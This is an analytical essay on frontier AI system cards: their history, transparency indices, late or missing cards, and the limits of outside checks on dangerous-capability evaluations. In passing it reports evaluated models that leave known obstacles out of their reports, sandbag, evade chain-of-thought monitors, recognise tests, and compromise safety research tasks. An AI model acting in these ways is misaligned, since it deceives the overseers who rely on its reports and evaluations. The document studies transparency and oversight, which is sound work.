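# System cards from frontier AI companies: transparency or selective disclosure?

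## What system cards are, and the case that they inform the public

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes when it releases a major new model. It describes what the model can do, which dangers the company's staff and outside testers looked for, what they found, and which safeguards are in place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others publish these reports, some under the older name "model card". Companies began publishing them before any law required it. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lets readers compare 28 cards from nine companies. Its entry for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, lists the card's length as 28,000 words.

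Defenders of system cards say the public learns things from them that it would otherwise never hear, many of them awkward for the company. Critics answer that each company chooses what to report, and that outsiders mostly have to trust what it says.

### From the model card to the system card

The format goes back to a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them then at Google. People who train a machine-learning model often hand it to others, who may use it for purposes it is poorly suited to. To address this, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

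The "Factors" section is central to the purpose of a model card. In it, developers list the groups of people, the instruments and the conditions across which a model's performance might vary. Under "quantitative analyses", they give results for each group and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide differences between them. In 2018, Timnit Gebru, who also worked on the model card paper, and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but as many as 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

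OpenAI used the name "system card" in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2, but the turning point came with GPT-4 in March 2023. "System" meant the model together with the filters, usage rules and monitoring around it. OpenAI described how more than 50 outside experts had probed GPT-4 for dangers, and how the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to give the model's size or the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. The GPT-4 card was largely for people wondering whether OpenAI should have released the model, rather than for developers deciding whether to use it, as Mitchell's card had been.

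OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) illustrates the shift. Its contents list runs to page 79, and everything from page 32 onward concerns dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The description of the training data and the bias evaluations, which are the closest equivalent to Mitchell's breakdown by group, each fill less than a page. The newer format informs the public about whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a question that did not arise for a face classifier in 2019, but gives far less information about what went into the model and for whom it works badly.

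Mitchell still asks for the older kind of disclosure, and in November 2026 she praised an example of it. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote with four others, discusses the card for a small, specialised image classifier that estimates whether a picture is child sexual abuse material. The card covers the classifier's architecture, intended use, category definitions and basic details of the training and test data. It also covers the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged images that are abuse material) and recall (the share of abuse material that the classifier flags).

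The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for reporting the gap and expect it to find the cause and show improvement. They also criticize the use of US racial categories, which do not measure how people look. A moderator can act on a number like this by lowering a threshold or sending more images to human review. The 79 pages on GPT-5.6 contain little that someone deploying the model could use in this way.

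### Safety frameworks and the tests behind them

Readers can understand the newer parts of a system card only alongside the company's safety framework, the published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and rates models "High" or "Critical" in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model at level CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, while a model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, places the model at CB-1 and short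 of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

A company reaches such a rating through dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological or cyber attack. The score comes out too low if testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability with tools, careful prompts and repeated attempts. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores come out too high when the test questions also appeared in the training data, a problem known as train-test overlap.

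Third-party evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute do some of the testing. They test a model or review a company's evidence on terms they agree with the company.

### The GPT-6.2 card, part by part

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. It begins with a change log, where OpenAI records later corrections. In the log for the previous card, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI noted that it had corrected health-test scores after finding a misconfiguration, and had rewritten the alignment section to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

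After the log come seven headline findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through them one at a time. OpenAI reports that:

1. the two models are its most capable releases for cybersecurity tasks;
2. Astra is its first public release to reach the High level for AI self-improvement;
3. both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work;
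4. resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safety rules) had slipped, after which OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse;
5. Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested;
6. in some tests Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers;
7. OpenAI had strengthened its defences against distillation, the training of a rival model on this one's outputs.

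A short section then covers internal deployment, because a model that can break into computers is a hazard inside the company too. OpenAI's staff used the models before the public did, under controls similar to those on outside use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had encrypted the saved copies of the model and set up monitoring that pages a human who can halt the work.

The second part, the preparedness assessment, supports the main decision, which is what level of safeguards the models need. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk, and rated Astra alone High for self-improvement. When GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, OpenAI explained that the model, if given suitable tools, did not need step-by-step human direction to discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to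 attack through them. In biology, the models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the tests for High and slightly better on the harder tests for Critical.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, also tested Astra's biological abilities and published its own account two weeks after the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) similarly describes mixed changes with no distinct jump. An early variant scored about 61% on a test of practical virology where the expert baseline is 21.6%. The testers also asked the model to help evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards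 had refused throughout, but a user might get past the filters with a jailbreak, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

The rest of the second part covers safeguards, and the argument that a company may responsibly sell a Critical model depends on them. OpenAI starts with threat modelling, working out the steps an attacker would have to complete. It then covers safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, filters that act while the model is answering, and the security of the model itself. OpenAI reasoned in the GPT-5.6 card that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so a barrier at each step can stop an attacker who has got past another.

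Part three covers the model's everyday safety and behaviour. Part four covers alignment (whether the model does what its developers and users intend) and monitorability (whether people could tell if it didn't). The UK AI Security Institute contributed its own findings here, which Mowshowitz discusses under the heading "Misaligned!".

### The defenders' case

Four of OpenAI's seven headline findings include bad news. People give extra weight to statements that hurt the speaker, and by that reasoning these four deserve more trust than the other three. But some of them hurt OpenAI less than others. Reporting that a model is the best yet at cybersecurity warns the public but also advertises the model. The third finding has no such upside, because a customer who wants to give an AI agent several days of programming will read "more likely to omit known obstacles" as a defect.

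Companies have also reported unfavorable results for models other than GPT-6.2. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, and that its score for avoiding overwriting users' data had fallen from 0.88 to 0.83. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, in tests as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. The companies tend to soften such results with phrases like "absolute rates remain low", but readers can disregard the phrasing and use the figures.

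The critics do this, which is the second argument for the cards. Mowshowitz writes of the self-improvement rating, "Kudos to OpenAI for admitting this rather than dodging", and says it is good that the company reported the jailbreak problem plainly. He then uses the findings to dispute OpenAI's conclusions. OpenAI reports that alignment scores held roughly steady. Mowshowitz replies that as models improve, tests become more misleading and the challenge grows, so a steady score means alignment is falling behind. The fifth finding supports him, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it does elsewhere. He concludes from the sixth that reading a model's chain of thought has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will, though he grants that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see both the reasoning and the actions. He could not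 have made this case without the card, though he had only OpenAI's measurements to work with.

Publishing system cards might easily never have become common practice, and the field of child-safety classifiers gives some idea of what happens without them. Platforms there have depended on a few opaque products. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the makers were reluctant to be the first to publish a card, partly because candour can attract criticism and even legal liability. Nobody can say whether the rival classifiers do better or worse than OpenAI's on images of Black children, because their makers have published nothing comparable. Companies publish cards for flagship language models partly out of habit and partly out of rivalry, and neither is a firm guarantee that they will continue.

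This leads to the argument that a poor card is better than no card. If critics attack OpenAI over the 61.3% figure it disclosed but leave its silent competitors alone, company lawyers will see that disclosure draws criticism, and the next company will publish less. Critics can counter this by also asking the silent companies whether they have looked for the same problem. A poor card can still do harm if officials or customers treat it as a certificate of safety, because they might have been more alert without it. The argument is therefore strongest when someone competent reads the card closely, and it gives no reason to stop asking for a better one.

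### Candour or reputation

A sceptic can grant all of this and still doubt the motive. Long, self-critical cards are good publicity for a company that wants to look responsible, and Anthropic is especially open to this suspicion because it has built its public identity on safety. Admitting a few regressions does such a company little harm and makes the reassuring parts more believable. The Opus 5.5 summary fits this reading. Alongside the regressions, Anthropic writes that the model matches or beats stronger models in its family on many tests, that catastrophic risk from misalignment remains low, and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. But an honest company with a good model would write much the same summary, so the text alone cannot reveal the motive. The motive also matters less than it seems to, because if a reputation for candour is profitable, the company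 has a reason to stay candid.

This reason may weaken just when the cards matter most. As models grow more dangerous, an accurate card becomes more likely to prompt a government ban or a public panic, and a company in a close race has more to lose from either. Companies will be able to cite trade secrets to justify vagueness, and quicker releases will leave outsiders less time to read the cards. But AI systems can run more experiments and search more records than a human team could, and more people will check the results. So far the record does not show a decline in candour about the worst risks. Anthropic published a higher estimate of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI published a higher self-improvement rating. Both companies released the models anyway, so neither admission has yet tested the incentive much.

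One sign that can help distinguish candour from reputation-building is whether a company keeps publishing a measure after its results worsen. OpenAI kept reporting its score for handling gory content when it fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for the new flagship and below 0.61 for the two smaller models. It has retired other tests, including two older ones for hidden malicious instructions, because it said recent models had nearly maxed them out. Dropping tests after poor results would suggest reputation-building.

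Another test is whether bad findings lead a company to act against its commercial interest. OpenAI's change to Astra after SecureBio's warning is a modest example, and a launch that a company cancelled because of its own tests would be a much better one. Court documents, leaks and incident reports can also later show what a company knew when it published a system card but left out of it.

An admission is also better evidence of candour if outsiders were unlikely to find the problem themselves. Hobbyists look for jailbreaks as soon as a model is out, so a company that admits to weak resistance reveals little. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have established that Astra had become better at evading the company's own monitors. A company under pressure could most easily drop this second kind of admission without anyone noticing.

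## What the cards leave out, and which came late or never

Omissions are easier to spot by comparing many companies than by reading a single card. The widest comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team has run since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The team asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model and gives a point for each adequate disclosure.

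The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 about the model itself, including its tests and risks; and 36 about what happens after release. Two researchers score each answer separately, and the company then has a week to respond. In 2025 these exchanges raised the average score by almost ten points.

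The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM's 95 is the highest score ever, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. A journal version by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) has the same title, and there seems to be no separate 2026 edition yet. The table gives total scores for eight of the 13 companies and the share of available points each earned on four topics.

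| Company | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
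| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

These scores are for companies rather than system cards, so a company can earn a point through its website, its privacy policy or a form it filled in for the Index. All questions count equally, so an organisation chart is worth as much as a risk evaluation. IBM, which put the cost of its small Granite model at about $10 million, gives away less by publishing the details than a company at the frontier would, and has fewer dangers to report.

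### How much of the 2025 decline is real

The 17-point fall overstates the change. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions for 2025, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. They also raised the standard. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The mix of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time and averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies that appear in both editions, the average fell by only five or six points. Seven of the nine scored lower, but large gains by IBM and the business-software company Writer offset much of their losses.

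The share of companies that agreed to write their own reports also fell, from 74% of those approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The seven that wrote their own scored 54 on average, and the six whose reports the Stanford team had to compile scored 25. Companies can disclose new information when they write their own reports, whereas the team can only use what is already public. But the companies that declined are probably also more secretive. They averaged 3.5 points on six questions that depend on something already public, such as a change log, while the others averaged 4.6.

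Some companies stopped disclosing information they had given before, which new questions cannot explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, withheld the size of its training data after disclosing it the year before. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it used, but gave only the type for Llama 4. OpenAI explained at some length in the GPT-4 card how it catches and punishes misuse, but included far less on the subject in its card for o3, a 2025 reasoning model. Several large companies did become less open, though by less than the headline average suggests.

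### Data, computing power and energy

Training data is the most persistent gap. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on five questions about the data's size, languages, subject matter and availability to outsiders. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI listed o3's training data as public internet data, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. This description, which would fit almost any large language model, scored zero.

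European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. They often publish it separately from the system card, so someone who reads only the cards will miss it. Five days after enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin counted 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

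Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they had used for the final training run. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most computing power to train. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed none of the key information on the energy use, water use or carbon emissions from building their models. Meta reported 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions for training Llama 4, but counted them as zero because it matches its electricity use with renewable energy.

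Some companies publish environmental figures elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Two months later, Google put the median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours. The French company Mistral estimated that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had emitted about 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Mistral scored zero on computing power in the Index, which covered a different model, Medium 3. The per-query figures leave out training, and most companies don't disclose how many queries they handle, so readers can't use these figures to calculate a total.

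Companies also publish little about what happens once people use the models. None gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 organisations in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* and called progress on public reporting uneven, even as companies share more information privately.

### Selective benchmark results

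Companies are much more forthcoming about test scores, which help sell the model. Twelve of the 13 companies published results for capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data, so readers cannot tell whether, or by how much, it inflated the scores.

A score can also mislead when the company leaves out how it was obtained. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. It mentioned this only in the small print, and LMArena said Meta should have been clearer. The public version later ranked 32nd.

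The other well-known case concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and there is no public evidence that it broke this agreement. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10% but differed from the version OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's score may well have been accurate, but people would have read it more cautiously if they had known about the funding and access.

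Even complete and honest results can be hard to compare. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom gathered 22 cards totaling about 476,000 words for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, the article behind the Free Systems index. They found that companies often test different things. Where two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. They do not think a company's own test is necessarily a bad one, since older tests may miss the dangers the company cares about. But each company can choose the tests on which its model looks best, and a reader comparing two cards often cannot tell which model is safer.

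### Open weights and technical papers

Meta and the leading Chinese developers can argue that they publish something more useful than a card. With Llama 4, Meta released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Researchers can measure its biases or try to get past its safety training without asking Meta's permission. For tests like these, open weights are more useful than a table of the company's own results.

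Open weights do not show what data Meta trained the model on, which dangers the company tested for, what its staff found or how people use the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against treating open weights as transparency, and notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Outside testing of the weights also starts too late to affect the decision to release them, and a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

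The Chinese papers supply some of what the cards leave out about how models are built. DeepSeek described its hardware, the length of its training run and how it divides computing power among its teams. It ranked third of the 13 companies for disclosure about computing power, where OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero. It also earned three-quarters of the points for basic information about the model, while OpenAI earned none. On risks, however, OpenAI scored 60%, DeepSeek 20% and Alibaba zero. DeepSeek's paper is therefore more useful than an OpenAI card to an engineer who wants to build a similar model, but much less informative for someone worried about biological weapons.

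According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of launch. For 813 it found no safety disclosure at all, though the companies may have run tests privately. The count includes models released before system cards were common anywhere, and a fair comparison would need the same count for American companies. Even so, nine out of 857 is very few. Technical papers and open weights make up for much of the secrecy about how a model was built, but little of the missing safety reporting.

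### Late and missing cards

American companies have also released important models without a card, or with one that came weeks later. The main disputed cases are these:

- **February 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research.** OpenAI published the card for this research agent weeks after launch, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.
- **March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released the model in late March and told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested it beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming". A six-page card appeared about three weeks after launch, a version with more detail on 28 April, and a longer technical report in late June. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company explained that it publishes one detailed report per model family, and that this one would follow general availability.
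- **April 2025, Llama 4.** Meta published a card on time, but safety researchers criticised it for being short and vague.
- **April 2025, GPT-4.1.** OpenAI published no card. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks.
- **July 2025, Grok 4.** xAI released the model on 9 July without a card. It said it had tested the model internally, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after launch.
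- **May 2026, Gemini 3.5.** Critics said in July 2026 that Google had published no comparable report for Gemini 3.5. It had in fact published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May.

The complaint about Gemini 3.5 is stronger if the comparison is with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks. For at least one later model, Google relied on old tests instead of running the full set again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* cites the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the grounds that the new translation model is less capable than that one. This is a sensible way to save effort on a translation tool, but for a flagship model, readers would want evidence that it really is less capable.

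The record after 2025 is better in some respects. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day the model launched, and xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the following April. Campsie and colleagues regard Grok 4.6 as the first in the series with extensive documentation. Google DeepMind's list of its model cards runs to November 2026, but it gives only one date for each card, either publication or latest update, so readers cannot tell from the list alone which cards came out with their models.

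### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the US government. xAI, which had just launched, was not among them. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. However, the scope includes only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

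In May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. In the text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses publicly. They must also explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, "if at all". They may withhold details of their risk management if publishing would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The definition of "frontier" is broader than in the first set and includes models that only match the most advanced ones.

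Neither text sets a deadline, so a company can defend almost any card it eventually publishes. But the companies acknowledged to the White House that users should understand their systems' known capabilities and limitations. A report published after six weeks of public use does not serve that purpose, so the natural reading is that companies should publish the report with the release.

On that reading, Grok 4 is the clearest breach of the Seoul commitments. xAI described the model as state of the art, so it meets the definition of frontier AI, and the company gave no reason that would fit the exception. Google broke both sets of commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as the leader on common benchmarks while there was no public report. Calling the release a preview does not change much, because anyone could use the model.

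Google also took months to confirm that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. It did so only in August, after 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing it of a breach of trust. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google maintained it was fulfilling its commitments. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would close the preview loophole.

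GPT-4.1 falls under the limit on scope. When CyberScoop asked about the missing card, OpenAI pointed to its 2023 statement of the commitments, which contains the same phrase about the current industry frontier. If "current" means the frontier on the day of each release, OpenAI owed no report, because stronger models were already available. If it means the frontier of July 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, OpenAI did owe one. The first reading is more natural, but it has the odd result that a company whose models are always slightly behind the leader's would never have to report on any of them, however many people used them.

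It is arguable whether OpenAI and Meta broke their commitments with Deep Research and Llama 4. OpenAI's card for Deep Research came weeks late, but an agent built on an existing line of models may not count as a significant new model. Meta published a card for Llama 4, so any breach would lie in how little it contained, and the companies never agreed on how much detail is enough. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a card, and neither set of commitments requires a separate report on severe risks. Most of the nine Chinese companies in the SemiAnalysis count had made no such promise, and only Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was among the original Seoul signatories.

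## Whether outsiders can check what the cards say

Readers can be unsure what to believe even when a company publishes its card on time and covers every topic in it. To check a claim, they need to determine separately whether the reported result is accurate, whether the testers pushed the model hard enough, and whether the result supports the company's conclusion.

One of OpenAI's tests on o3 shows how a correct number can mislead. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends making the model find every correct answer, and when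 it ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI hid nothing, since it had stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But a reader reassured by the equal scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

### The critique of June 2025

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked companies' safety practices, reviewed the dangerous capability evaluations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe. The companies gave scores and a verdict but little reasoning to connect them.

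OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the other that OpenAI thought the test was close to its ceiling. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but it did not explain why o3 had not reached that point or what score would have shown that it had.

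DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold for stronger biological safeguards, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant.

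High scores on written questions do not prove that a model is dangerous, because growing a virus also takes manual skill. A company may have good reasons to think that a novice would still get stuck in the laboratory, but Stein-Perlman complained that readers never saw those reasons. He asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought would be easy. He also wanted better elicitation and some real accountability, which he expected to be harder.

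### How elicitation changes a score

Stein-Perlman found only scattered evidence about elicitation because the companies published so little about it, but some of the gaps were large. On one set of AI research tasks, a version of Claude scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, though METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24, an improvement one-tenth the size of the gap between the two testers' scores. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why.

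DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, and the result rose to about 0.72.

A simple calculation shows why repeated attempts matter so much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a task one time in five therefore has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. (This is an illustration and does not reconstruct DeepMind's figure.)

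The gain is smaller when the model can't solve some tasks at all. Suppose it solves half the tasks in a test 40% of the time and never solves the others. Its average on a single attempt is again 0.2, but five attempts raise it only to 0.46. Readers therefore can't work out the five-attempt score from the single-attempt score, and the company has to report both.

Which score matters more depends on the danger. Someone writing an attack on a computer system can often see at once whether each attempt works, so one success in five may be enough. Someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before noticing the mistake, so the single-attempt score is closer to the real risk.

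Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge. Before another model's release, SecureBio compared it with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests. SecureBio had to correct for these refusals to make the comparison meaningful.

### Whether reporting has improved

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns complaints like these into a checklist of 28 criteria for companies reporting chemical and biological tests. Twenty-three experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on it. The criteria include giving a sample question, naming the exact version of the model, describing the elicitation and saying which safeguards were switched on.

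Under STREAM, a company should also report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before the test. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. They treat a higher score as minor evidence of danger that calls for more testing. If details are too dangerous to publish, a company can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

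The standard covers only the reporting, so a company could describe a poor test and still meet every criterion, though readers could then see that the test was poor.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one company, so each company could have improved by copying the others. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. No company gave a sample question or full details of elicitation, or said what finding would have overturned its conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so these results are a baseline for judging later cards.

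*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's 2026 card with four of the company's earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula did not test the models. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal test software, private evaluation methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use.

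OpenAI has published similar results for GPT-6 Astra. It simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and reported about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Internal tasks may be more realistic than a public benchmark, but nobody outside the company can rerun them. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may differ from those it published at launch, because it may have tested later versions. A reader who finds two different scores for one model therefore can't assume that either is a mistake.

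Simula's sharpest criticism of Anthropic is that its system card reported a safety finding quietly, under a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The ratio is worrying, but readers also need the underlying rate, because a behaviour can become seven times more common and still be rare. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

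It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about train-test overlap and about how its models compare with rivals. But Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contaminated training data, and had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. An outsider who gets a lower score than Anthropic did therefore can't tell whether Anthropic overstated the result or the safeguard interfered. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders could not run the models at all, because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with a US export control directive.

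The newer cards contain more information in some places. For example, OpenAI printed confidence intervals for GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests. It is harder to tell from Simula's broad review whether companies now explain their biological results better than they did in 2025. Someone would have to apply the STREAM criteria to the 2026 cards to find out.

### What outside evaluators can see

Third-party evaluators can run tests that ordinary readers can't, but they often have little time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time it is hard to design new tests for a particular model, fix the ones that fail and run them again. Charnock and colleagues see progress in some recent evaluations,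 including METR's, where testers had more time and could read the model's chain of thought.

Short deadlines can also prevent outsiders from checking a repair. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks for cyberattacks. But the institute could not run the tests needed to verify this, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the repair.

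Permission to publish is of limited use when an evaluator can't reach a verdict, as happened to Apollo with GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Apollo concluded that the model was so aware of being tested, and the testing period so short, that good behaviour showed neither that it was aligned nor that it wasn't.

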